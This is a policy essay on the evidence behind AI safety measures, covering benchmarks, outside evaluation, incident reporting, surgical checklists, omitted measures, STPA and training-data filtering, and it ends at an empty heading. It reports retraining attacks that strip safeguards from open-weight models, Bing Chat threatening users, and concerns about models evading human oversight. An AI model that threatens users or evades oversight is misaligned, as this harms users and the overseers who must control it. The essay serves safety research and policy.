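Developers often combine several safeguards, an approach known as defence in depth. Suppose three layers each miss one attack in ten. If their failures are independent, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), but if all three miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through. A drafter therefore needs tests of the whole combination, because each layer's score doesn't show how often the layers fail together.

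The tests are also narrow. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 standard tests of AI safety and found that 81% covered only risks the designers had defined beforehand. They also found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which ignore how bad each failure is, and warned that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does.

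One paper suggests multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. The self-harm requests made up 0.05% of real queries and the sexual ones 5.93%. So the model would answer a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries (0.022 × 0.0005) and a sexual one about once in 110 (0.152 × 0.0593), roughly 800 times as often. The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't match its own formula. This measure is better than a raw refusal rate, but it doesn't show what people did with the answers.

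### Third-party evaluation

There appears to be no controlled study of whether outside evaluation makes AI models safer. The best evidence is a few individual cases. The most detailed is METR's 2026 review, in which outsiders questioned Anthropic's judgement about its AI-research threshold.

This is the equivalent of a medical case report. It shows that outsiders with good access can reach a less reassuring conclusion than the company did. It doesn't show that they were right, that Anthropic changed its safeguards as a result, or that anyone was safer, so the evidence on the outcome drafters care about is of very low certainty.

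Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, writes that the success of red teaming depends on the testers' expertise and creativity, and that nobody can try every input or every use. Users may also behave quite differently from testers. These limits apply to outside evaluators as much as to a company's own staff, although an evaluator's independence does remove the error that comes from the company's interest in a good result.

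Researchers could get better evidence about outside testing fairly soon. A company's own staff and an outside team could test the same model without seeing each other's results, and researchers could then count the dangerous abilities each team missed. Repeating this on a few dozen models would show how much outside testing adds to detection, but not how much it reduces harm.

### Incident reporting

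The evidence for incident reporting is even weaker. Nobody seems to have compared AI developers that must report incidents with those that don't have to.

Reporting can reduce harm only if someone notices a failure, reports it to people who understand it, and those people change something. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 met all three conditions, since the incident became public and OpenAI then tightened its rules. But OpenAI would have had strong reasons to act even if it had published nothing.

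*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes the case of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in February 2023 sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on it, so researchers elsewhere could not learn which technical and management decisions had caused it. That was a loss, although nobody can say which later failure a report would have prevented.

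A good study of incident reporting would be hard to design. A new duty to report raises the number of recorded incidents whether or not AI is becoming safer, so comparing counts from before and after would be misleading. It would be better to check whether a failure that one company reports becomes rarer at the others. Most reports will also concern ordinary failures, and these reports help prevent catastrophes only if the near misses they describe resemble the catastrophes.

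### Testing a whole checklist in surgery

Companies adopt safety documents whole, so drafters also need to know whether a complete list of measures works. Surgeons have tested one such list, the WHO's 19-item Surgical Safety Checklist. The team confirms the items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include the patient's identity, known allergies, and a count of the sponges and needles.

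*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. Complications fell by more than a third and deaths by almost half. Britain's National Health Service began a national checklist programme within weeks, and almost 6,000 hospitals worldwide used the checklist or expressed interest in it.

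Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) used this requirement to study 101 hospitals and found no significant change in deaths or complications.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients or procedures, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
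| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Source of the results | Trained data collectors and surgical teams | Administrative health records |
| Use of the checklist | All six tracked safety steps done for 56.7% of patients, up from 34.2% | 99% or 100% reported by almost all large community hospitals |

Many people blamed poor use of the checklist. In an editorial, Harvard patient-safety expert Lucian Leape doubted the near-perfect compliance figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Gagliardi, Straus, Urbach and colleagues (2014) interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*. They found, consistent with Leape's doubts, that teams went through the list inconsistently and often wrongly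 recorded it as complete. But in the 2009 hospitals, more than two-fifths of patients missed at least one of the six steps after the hospitals introduced the checklist, and outcomes improved anyway.

Supporters of the checklist also argue, less convincingly, that the Ontario study measured outcomes too early, because staff need time to change their habits. Urbach and colleagues measured outcomes over three months, starting three months after each hospital introduced its checklist, and found similar results with longer and shorter periods. Haynes and colleagues resumed measuring even earlier, in the first week after the checklist was introduced.

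Another possibility is that checklists help most where care is worse. A hospital in Chile found almost 30% lower odds of death after adopting the list, and *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation and its impact* suggests that a benefit may be a sign that a hospital hasn't yet reached a high standard. But the same paper describes the hospital's care as comparable to that of similar centres in rich countries. In the 2009 study, complications also fell at the high-income hospitals, from 10.3% to 7.1%. Ontario's patients were at lower risk, since 61% of the procedures didn't involve an overnight stay, compared with about 10% in the 2009 study. But among Ontario's inpatients, deaths fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was not statistically significant either.

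The checklist's benefit may also have come from a change in culture. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes the debate over this. Each of the eight pilot hospitals had a local project leader and support from management, while Ontario's hospitals were responding to a government. Urbach and colleagues note that other studies with large effects included team training or a wider safety programme. However, most Ontario hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, and those that adopted the checklist early did no better than those that adopted it late.

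Finally, the 2009 study may have overstated the checklist's benefit. It had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as before, so some of the improvement could have come from other changes or from staff knowing that researchers were watching. Haynes and colleagues found that an observer in the operating room made no difference to the result, which answers part of this objection. *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams*, from 2011, found only limited evidence that hospital checklists worked. None of the 13 studies in a later review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, was a randomised trial.

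The two results conflict less than they appear to. Ontario's figures are compatible with anything from 20% lower odds of death to 3% higher odds, which rules out a near-halving but not a useful benefit. If the fall from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months. Most likely, the checklist helps somewhat when a team takes it seriously, and the mandate mostly led teams to tick the boxes without doing so.

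### Whether companies did what they promised

AI companies' compliance is harder to judge than a hospital's. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to assess it for the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and searched for what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own documents showed that it had met it, and 0 otherwise.

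The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. Companies did worst on security for model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security practices private. Some of the companies that scored zero don't primarily develop models, so they have few weights to protect. But Wang and colleagues relied on the companies' own statements, which can make conduct look better than it is, as self-reports did in Ontario's hospitals. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody knows what the companies would have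 done without them.

It should be much easier to establish whether a company has published a safety framework, yet even these counts differ. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reported that eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had no framework in November 2025, and SaferAI listed six a month later. Checking whether a company followed its framework is harder. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's researchers found many commitments too vague to determine whether the company had kept them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still identifies gaps in the evidence on both compliance with voluntary commitments and the real-world effect of safeguards.

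### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

People disagree about what drafters should do in the meantime. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noticed a surge in calls for "evidence-based policy" during the 2024 fight over SB 1047, many of them from people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. Governor Newsom used similar language when he vetoed the bill. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should wait until they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. A group of 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani took the milder position that the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

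The case for waiting is that an untested rule can waste money, divert staff from measures that work, and be hard to remove once everyone has organised their work around it. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen*, an essay critical of this view, also attributes to it the claim that premature rules stifle innovation and block AI's benefits. The surgical checklist is quite a good example for this side, because governments adopted it based on a study with no comparison group, and the results in Ontario were disappointing.

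Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased, so a policy that waits for it will neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. Researchers study problems that are easy to measure, such as openly offensive statements, more than those that are harder to measure, such as subtle prejudice. Much of the research also comes from companies that regulation would affect, or from academics they have funded. Above all, a technology can look safe until it fails. They cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

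They also compare today's calls for evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, which asked for more research in order to delay regulation. The history is accurate, but it only shows that people can misuse the argument for more evidence. They complain that five of Bommasani's co-authors had undisclosed industry ties. The co-authors should have disclosed them, but the argument could still be right.

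Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do with its systems, for example by banning a release. Process rules govern how a developer works, for example by requiring it to document risks or report incidents. They concede that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is no reason to postpone process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including incident reporting and independent risk assessments. In February 2025, only the EU had enacted incident reporting among the seven jurisdictions they compared, and none fully required independent assessments. California and New York have since passed reporting rules.

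The two camps are closer on process rules than they sound, and their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether such rules should be compulsory. Bommasani's group also called for incident reporting and monitoring, though it gave regulators no particular role. Bommasani also co-wrote the study by Wang and colleagues, which recommends that companies make verifiable disclosures.

Ontario's experience supports both sides. The province's reporting rule helped make the largest study in the 2024 review possible, as Casper and colleagues would predict. But it also produced compliance figures close to 100%, which staff said were often false. Casper and colleagues think documentation works when outsiders can scrutinise it. Ontario published its figures hospital by hospital, but this wasn't enough because the hospitals were still reporting on themselves. Process rules take little effort to adopt,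 but they can create false confidence if nobody checks the paperwork.

### Measures against harms that have not happened

Both positions face a problem when the harm has never occurred. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a particular kind of AI-assisted attack, and a filter would halve it. Attacks would occur on average about once a century without the filter and once every two centuries with it, too rarely for anyone to confirm the difference by counting them. Haynes and colleagues could detect a change with fewer than 8,000 patients because the complication rate was 11% before the checklist was introduced.

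Anyone who insists on outcome data before acting will therefore never get it, or will get it only after several disasters. Kasirzadeh would shift the burden of proof to developers. Until better tests exist, she suggests applying the precautionary principle to the most capable models, so that developers have to show a model is safe before they scale it up or release it. But she also says that no amount of red teaming can guarantee safety. Because decisive evidence is unobtainable, a strict version of her rule could block every advanced model, just as a strict demand for outcome data would block every safeguard.

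A more workable standard is to ask for the best evidence someone could realistically collect, and for more of it when a mistake would have serious consequences. For filters, drafters can't wait for data on prevented attacks, but they can reasonably require a developer to show results like Anthropic's for the version it actually releases, along with the share of harmless requests that version refuses. This standard suits filters because such tests take months and a bad filter is easy to replace.

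Incident reporting needs less evidence before adoption because it costs little and would supply data for judging other measures. Independent evaluation needs a moderate amount of evidence. It is also a process rule, but good evaluators are scarce, so requiring it everywhere at once could produce many shallow reviews.

A compulsory pause in development is the hardest case. It could be the most valuable measure if the danger is real, but it would sacrifice a great deal if it isn't, and no experiment can settle whether it is. Casper and colleagues' argument for process rules doesn't cover a pause, and demanding more evidence won't resolve the question. Drafters have to decide how much they are willing to give up to avoid a risk whose size they don't know.

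Lawmakers could at least learn from the rules they do adopt. Ontario's hospitals introduced their checklists at different times over more than two years, which helped researchers separate the effect of the list from other changes. Comparing Illinois, which will require audits from 2027, with California, which doesn't, probably won't isolate the effect of audits in the same way. The same few developers operate in both states, and an audit of a company in Illinois affects the models it sells in California. Researchers will probably have to compare those companies before and after the law, without a comparison group, as Haynes and colleagues did in 2009.

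## Why plausible measures are left out without being examined

Researchers mostly test measures that are already on a list. If drafters leave a measure out, researchers may never produce the evidence that would get it into a later document. Readers can't tell from the finished document whether the drafters examined the measure and rejected it, discussed it without keeping a record, or never thought of it.

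### Telling the three kinds of omission apart

Showing that drafters rejected a measure requires a dated text that names the measure and gives a reason for rejecting it. Legislatures come closest to supplying such a text. California's committee explained why it postponed the audits in SB 53, but not specifically why legislators later removed them.

If drafters considered a measure but recorded no reasons, there is often a trace of it in an earlier draft, meeting notes or a submission they received. For example, Uuk and colleagues had the isolation of dangerous models on their starting list of 110 items. They may have debated it at length before dropping it, or deleted it while tidying up.

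The hardest explanation to prove is that drafters never considered a measure. An investigator has to rule out the other explanations by checking the candidate list, the documents the drafters cited and the comments they received, and then asking the drafters. They may have forgotten, and few people will admit to missing something obvious. Publication dates help a little, because drafters are unlikely to have rejected an idea that nobody had published yet.

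Schuett and colleagues' 2023 survey, for example, leaves out whistleblower protection. They may have overlooked it, or they may have thought of it and cut it to keep the survey short.

People who want an omitted measure included can dispute the drafters' reason for rejecting it, or ask for a reason if none was given. If the drafters never considered the measure, someone has to make the case for it from the beginning.

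### Causes that the documents show

The drafters' own texts are enough to show that some causes led to omissions. Other causes are inferred. They were present and could explain an omission, but nobody has linked them to one.

A single decision about which threat models to include can remove dozens of measures from a framework. Cohere, for example, excluded autonomous AI from its framework, so it had no need to examine any of the measures against that risk.

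The same narrowing affects the tests that companies use. Most of the 210 safety benchmarks in the review by Yu and colleagues covered only predefined risks. Of the rest, 33 looked for new forms of familiar risks, five dealt with problems that other researchers had documented but safety testers rarely tested for, and two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. One such neglected problem is distribution shift, in which a model performs worse on data unlike its training data. Machine-learning researchers know it well, so safety testers could have found it by reading more widely.

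Writing for a particular reader also narrows a document's scope. Saeri and colleagues found that their 13 documents paid comparatively little attention to what regulators, purchasers, users and affected communities could do. A proposal for governments to set up AI governance institutes did not fit any of their 23 subcategories. A company's framework can reasonably leave out that measure because a developer can't carry it out, but a reader could easily mistake a list written for developers for a list of everything worth doing.

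Copying is the other cause that anyone can check by comparing texts. Uuk and colleagues reused the 2023 survey's statements but not its respondents' suggestions, which shows how an omission can pass from one list to the next. They might have missed the same measures even if they had started from scratch.

### Causes with weaker evidence

Secrecy explains some omissions, and was part of OpenAI's reason for no longer tracking nuclear risks. It may also explain why some frameworks leave out security measures, though this is an inference. A company that publishes nothing about how it protects model weights may lack the protections, or it may have them and keep quiet to avoid helping attackers. A framework can therefore omit a measure that the company's staff carry out every day. However, Amazon described its security in detail, so secrecy is a limited excuse.

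There is some evidence that measures are left out because the people who would pay for them object. Opponents of SB 53 probably got its audit requirement removed, but legislators had already examined it. Inside a company, a manager can object to an expensive measure in a private meeting, and staff may learn not to propose such measures. That would explain some gaps in company frameworks, but no published record shows it happening.

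The idea that deadlines cause drafters to leave out measures is also an inference. The chairs of the European code published their second draft three weeks after comments on the first one closed, so they had to handle about 17 submissions a day. Some good proposals probably got too little attention, but nobody seems to have identified one that the chairs left out for that reason.

Drafters may also prefer measures that an auditor can check, but this is a weak general explanation for missing measures. An auditor can easily confirm that a company has a risk committee, but finding out whether anyone listens to it is much harder. The best evidence for this preference is indirect, because it concerns choices about tests. Yu and colleagues found that benchmarks mostly use prompts designed for easy measurement, and that 143 of the 210 test only isolated exchanges with a model, although people often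 use AI in long conversations. The drafters of the European code did the opposite when they replaced performance indicators with written reports.

### Conditions that do not reduce to an action

Some things that make an organisation safer are hard to write as instructions. The usual example is safety culture, which includes whether engineers feel free to report a mistake and whether managers want to hear about it.

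The 16 items that Saeri and colleagues could not classify came from eight of their 13 documents. The researchers commented that broad conditions such as safety culture "do not easily translate into discrete, implementable actions". But only two of the 16 items are about culture. One is that senior managers should express safety values and guide their staff, and the other is that policies should encourage critical thinking and put safety first.

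The rest include training staff to understand AI and its risks, choosing people from varied disciplines and backgrounds, and supporting outside safety researchers. Another is to design models so that retraining them for malicious purposes costs too much. This is a specific technical idea, so an idea can fall outside a classification without being vague.

All 16 items appeared in published documents, so they have not been left out yet. But a later drafter could start from the 23 subcategories and never see them. This is an inference, though it resembles what happened to the suggestions in the 2023 survey. Saeri and colleagues also leave open whether the measures that few documents mention, such as protections against conflicts of interest, are neglected or just uncommon.

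Drafters can partly solve the problem by asking for signs that the condition is met, as the European code does by giving examples of a healthy risk culture. A company could still run a staff survey and ignore the results.

### The fault-tree experiments

These causes would do less damage if readers noticed when a list was incomplete. Psychologists tested something close to this in the 1970s with fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to sort the possible causes of a failure into branches.

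Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how changes to a fault tree diagram affected people's estimates. Their tree showed why a car might fail to start. The full version had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, plus a final branch called "all other problems". Each branch except the last listed specific causes, such as loose connections or an empty tank.

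The researchers asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed because the car would not start, and to estimate how many delays came from each branch. One group saw the full tree. Two other groups saw trees missing three of the named branches and were not told that anything had been removed. If those students had allowed for the missing branches, they would have counted all the delays from those branches under "all other problems".

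*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the averages, including those from a repeat of the study with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience.

| Group | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share that would fully cover the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | – |
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief branches | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
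| Students, no battery, fuel or engine branches | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief branches | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column comes from the students who saw the full tree. They gave the starting system 19.5%, ignition 14.4%, mischief 5.1% and other problems 7.8%, a total of 46.8%. The students who saw the first shortened tree gave "all other problems" only 14%. They spread most of the difference over the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged that a car was less likely to fail to start.

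Everyone's instructions had included a warning that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". This is the most worrying detail for drafters, because many of them rely on a similar warning.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which may be slightly harsh. Mechanics who saw the full tree assigned 38.1 percentage points to the branches that the shortened tree left out. With the shortened tree, "all other problems" rose by 15.5 points, or about 41% of that. For students who saw the same shortened tree, the figure was about 16% (6.2 out of 39 points). Experience may have helped, although with groups of 13 and 16 mechanics the difference could be due to chance. Even though they dealt with the subject every working day, the mechanics still failed to allow for more than half of what was missing.

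Later researchers have disagreed about the reason. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations. The first is availability, in which people underestimate causes that do not come to mind. The second is ambiguity, in which people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to and put it under one they can see. The third is credibility, in which people assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. If credibility plays a part, a list from a respected institute could mislead readers more than one from an unknown author.

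Professional analysts have missed branches, with serious results. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the five emergency cooling systems were supposed to be independent, but a single fire damaged them all because their control cables ran close together. Slovic and colleagues also describe the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems.

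### How far this applies to lists of measures

The experiments suggest that people tend to overestimate how complete a list is, but they are weaker evidence about drafting. The students were answering a questionnaire, whereas drafters often have months and can consult colleagues. The researchers also compared people's estimates with other people's estimates rather than with real breakdowns. Causes of a breakdown have shares that add up to 100%, while safety measures overlap and have no fixed total, so a missing measure leaves no obvious shortfall. That could make omissions even harder to notice.

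A more important difference is that the researchers did not ask anyone to name the missing branches. People can evidently find gaps when asked to look, as the respondents to the 2023 survey did.

Almost no two experts suggested the same addition, which hints that many other things were still missing from the list. If it had lacked only a few things, several experts would probably have noticed the same ones. However, people who answer an open question often stop after one or two ideas and may describe similar ideas in different words, which could also explain the small overlap.

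Nobody seems to have repeated the fault-tree experiment with safety measures, although it would be cheap to run. Researchers could give one group of policy staff a full list and another group the same list without the measures on insider threats, for example, then ask each group how well its list covers the main risks.

### The case for short lists

Many drafters deliberately keep their lists short, for good reasons. Every extra item takes time from the others. A team that has to confirm 200 items before a release will probably start ticking them without thinking. Surgical teams skipped steps even on a checklist of only 19 items. A company with a small safety staff also gains little from a long list if it can't tell which measures matter most.

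Including a measure against a remote danger can itself do harm. Slovic and colleagues explain that discussing an unlikely hazard makes it easier to imagine, so people judge it more likely whatever the evidence. In their example, scientists raised the hypothetical risks of recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) in the 1970s, and the public first praised them for their responsibility, then became alarmed, and eventually vilified them. A drafter could reasonably worry that a list full of speculative dangers would distract companies from more likely ones.

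These arguments support rejecting measures, but they don't justify failing to examine them, because length causes problems in the final document, not in the list of candidates. Drafters can consider 300 measures, publish 20, and put their reasons for rejecting the rest in an annex that most readers won't read.

In 2023, the UK government instead stated openly in its guidance, which was fairly long, that there were "valuable measures not yet considered". It did not claim the list was final and expected it to need regular updates. This was more honest than presenting the list as complete. But people in the fault-tree experiments received an equally clear warning and still made too little allowance for what was missing. The government could also have named any measures it had considered and dropped.

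### Systematic hazard analysis

System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step method that can find missing measures by examining how an organisation controls a danger and where that control could fail. It grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who argued in the early 2000s that accidents can come from interactions between people, software and equipment, even when no part breaks. Older methods, such as fault trees, mostly trace chains of failures in individual parts.

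In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems: a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a program that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that STPA's four steps work for AI but need some adaptation, because AI models can be hard to understand and their abilities can be uncertain.

Here is how a drafter might use the method on a company that has released a chatbot with filters against weapons requests. The example is invented and much simpler than a real analysis.

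1. **Define the losses, hazards and boundary.** The loss is that people die in an attack. The hazard is that the public has access to a model whose filters no longer work. The boundary contains what the company can control, including its own products and staff but not its competitors' models.
2. **Draw who controls what.** A safety officer is the controller and the released model is the controlled process. The officer can suspend access, which is a control action. Misuse reports give the officer feedback about the model.
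3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** The officer might fail to suspend access after attackers find a way round the filters, or might suspend it too late. Restoring access before engineers have tested the repair would also be unsafe.
4. **Work out how each could happen.** The analyst looks for missing feedback, mistaken beliefs about the system and bad decision rules, then turns each one into a safety requirement.

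For the officer who does not suspend access, the fourth step might produce the following.

| Possible explanation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Misuse reports go to customer support and never reach the officer | Staff send serious reports directly to the officer within a set time |
| The officer believes the filters cover every product, but a new product runs without them | An automatic check confirms that the filters are running on every product |
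| Company rules require two confirmed cases before a suspension, and each takes a week to confirm | The officer may suspend access first and confirm the case afterwards |

The drafter then looks for each requirement in the draft document. A list could include misuse monitoring and filters but lack any rule about who receives the reports. An analyst using STPA finds that gap because the method requires them to draw the connection between the monitoring and the filters. The drafter can still decide that the requirement is too detailed to include, but the omission would then be deliberate.

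STPA takes a lot of work and good access to the development team. For the insulin system, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months. For the image generators, she conducted eight interviews and ran a workshop with 15 participants. Rismani and colleagues chose their cases partly because they could work closely with the development teams, which an outside drafter usually can't do.

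The method also depends on the analyst's initial choices. If the analyst leaves discrimination out of the list of losses, the later steps won't produce measures against it. Rismani and colleagues point out that people disagree about which harms from AI count, whereas everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss. Their case studies give good reason to think the method is usable, but they don't test whether it finds more omissions than an experienced drafter would with a few days to think.

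### Answering comments and recording rejections

Drafters who have less time can start by publishing their replies to the comments they receive. US agencies generally have to respond to significant comments when they issue a binding rule. Drafters of voluntary guidance usually don't have to, so a commenter whose proposal is left out has to guess why. ISO committees record a response to each comment but mostly don't share these responses outside the committee.

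By replying to proposals, drafters would record many decisions that now go unrecorded. The drafters of the European code could not have written hundreds of individual letters in three weeks, but they could have grouped the proposals by subject and answered each group in a paragraph. Replies would still not cover measures that nobody proposed.

A register of rejected measures would also include ideas that the drafters found themselves. For each measure, it would give the source, the date, the decision, the reason and the evidence that would change the decision. Developers of the programming language Python similarly keep rejected proposals online, usually with an explanation, so that people who later have the same idea can see the earlier objections.

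For example, Uuk and colleagues could have recorded the objection that bad actors can use open-source models to avoid identifiers on AI-generated content, and said they would reconsider the measure if those models added identifiers too. A reader who cared more about honest companies labelling their content could then point out that the objection does not apply to those companies.

Companies have understandable reasons to resist recording why they rejected a safeguard. If a company writes that it rejected one because of the cost, and an accident follows, the entry could become evidence in a lawsuit. Some reasons would also reveal weaknesses in the company's security. A company could give the complete register to a regulator and publish a shorter version, but the public would then have to trust the regulator to read it. Drafters may also write respectable reasons for decisions they made on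 other grounds, though even a false reason is easier to challenge than no reason.

### The "only in research" category

Drafters often either include a measure or leave it out, which is awkward when the measure is promising but untested. In its clinical guidelines, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has a third option, which is to recommend that doctors use a treatment only in research, such as a trial. Under the GRADE system, a guideline panel can do this when the evidence is too thin to recommend the treatment, more research could settle much of the uncertainty, and the research would be worth its cost.

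AI safety documents could use the same category for methods such as making a model expensive to retrain for malicious purposes. The entry would explain what researchers still need to find out, such as how much the method raises an attacker's costs and whether it makes the model less useful to everyone else. Companies would not have to adopt the method in the meantime, but later drafters would know it existed and why it was not yet recommended.

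The category suits measures that researchers can test fairly quickly. It is much less useful for a compulsory pause in development, which they can't test in a trial. Drafters would also have to set a review date and find someone to pay for the research. Otherwise a measure could stay in the category for years, and companies could cite its status as a reason to do nothing.

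## Four measures traced from proposal to evidence

Drafters can list a measure years before anyone tests it, and researchers can test measures that no drafter has listed. Four examples illustrate this: filtering dangerous material out of training data, isolating models during testing and internal use, changing what training text says about AI, and keeping financial interests out of safety decisions.

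### Filtering dangerous material from training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. Before pretraining, a developer can remove dangerous text, such as papers on making viruses more infectious, so that the model never learns from it.

Data filtering has no clear inventor. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites research from 2021 on its drawbacks, including its cost and the damage it can do to data quality. Guidance documents from the UK government and from Anthony Barrett and colleagues listed the measure in 2023. Uuk and colleagues cited both, along with a 2024 paper by Google's Gemini team, when they included "data curation" in their survey. The European code and China's framework later included forms of it. Saeri and colleagues found data governance measures in seven of their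 13 documents, but that category also covers privacy and data quality, so fewer documents may mention filtering.

The drafters of 2023 appear to have had no direct test of whether filtering training data prevents a model from learning about weapons. O'Brien and colleagues ran one in 2025. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all the data and the others on filtered versions.

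The full filter worked in two stages. A program first searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list of biology keywords, which cleared more than 90% of documents with little computation. A small AI classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The researchers also tried a stricter version that removed every document the keyword search flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

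To measure the result, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. The original questions were a poor test, because always picking the longest answer would get 46% right. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested their models without showing the options side by side, and in that format the filtered models did no better than chance. They found no loss of unrelated abilities.

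The more important result concerns open-weight models, which users can retrain. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining. The filtered models still resisted retraining after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the filtered knowledge either, although it quickly undid the main competing method.

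This is strong evidence for a narrow claim. The models were small and far from the best available, and the questions tested facts rather than the practical skill of making a weapon. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips. That costs very little, so a determined attacker could afford much more retraining. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is getting good training data. The dataset they used for the attack came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. They concede that nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

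Filtering also fails if the attacker gives the model the missing information. When the researchers gave a filtered model a relevant passage, it answered questions about the passage well. Campos and colleagues had warned about this weakness in models that read long documents. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, helped with this problem. It trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of dangerous topics. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

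Filtering training data may work better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. If they are right, a document that recommends "filtering harmful data" without naming the harm recommends both a promising measure and a doubtful one.

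By August 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering pretraining data, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the results. As of December 2026, many frameworks list filtering, but usually as an option. The European code, for example, lists it as one of eight possible technical measures. Drafters now have good reason to ask developers for the share of data removed and the results of a retraining attack, among other details, especially when a developer plans to release a model's weights.

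### Isolating models under test and limiting internal use

A company can run a model in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet and the company's other systems. It can also restrict what the model may do when employees use it. Both measures protect people outside the company from an unreleased model.

Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues in 2023 gave isolation moderately strong support. A year later, Uuk and colleagues dropped it from their list, along with the idea of treating internal use like a public release.

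The companies' frameworks concentrated on other dangers. None of the nine elements that METR looked for covers the isolation of a model under test. The closest is security for model weights, which guards against theft of the model rather than harm by it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required safeguards before deployment for models at its High threshold. Only models at the Critical threshold also needed safeguards during development. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 dealt mainly with models the company had released, but it covered internal use "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight.

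Anthropic's written commitments went further. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes Anthropic's requirement for an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and explains how the company has reduced them. California's SB 53 also required large developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use. By the summer of 2026, some documents therefore covered the subject, but mostly by requiring developers to explain their approach or by setting rules for more dangerous future models.

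### The incidents of 2026

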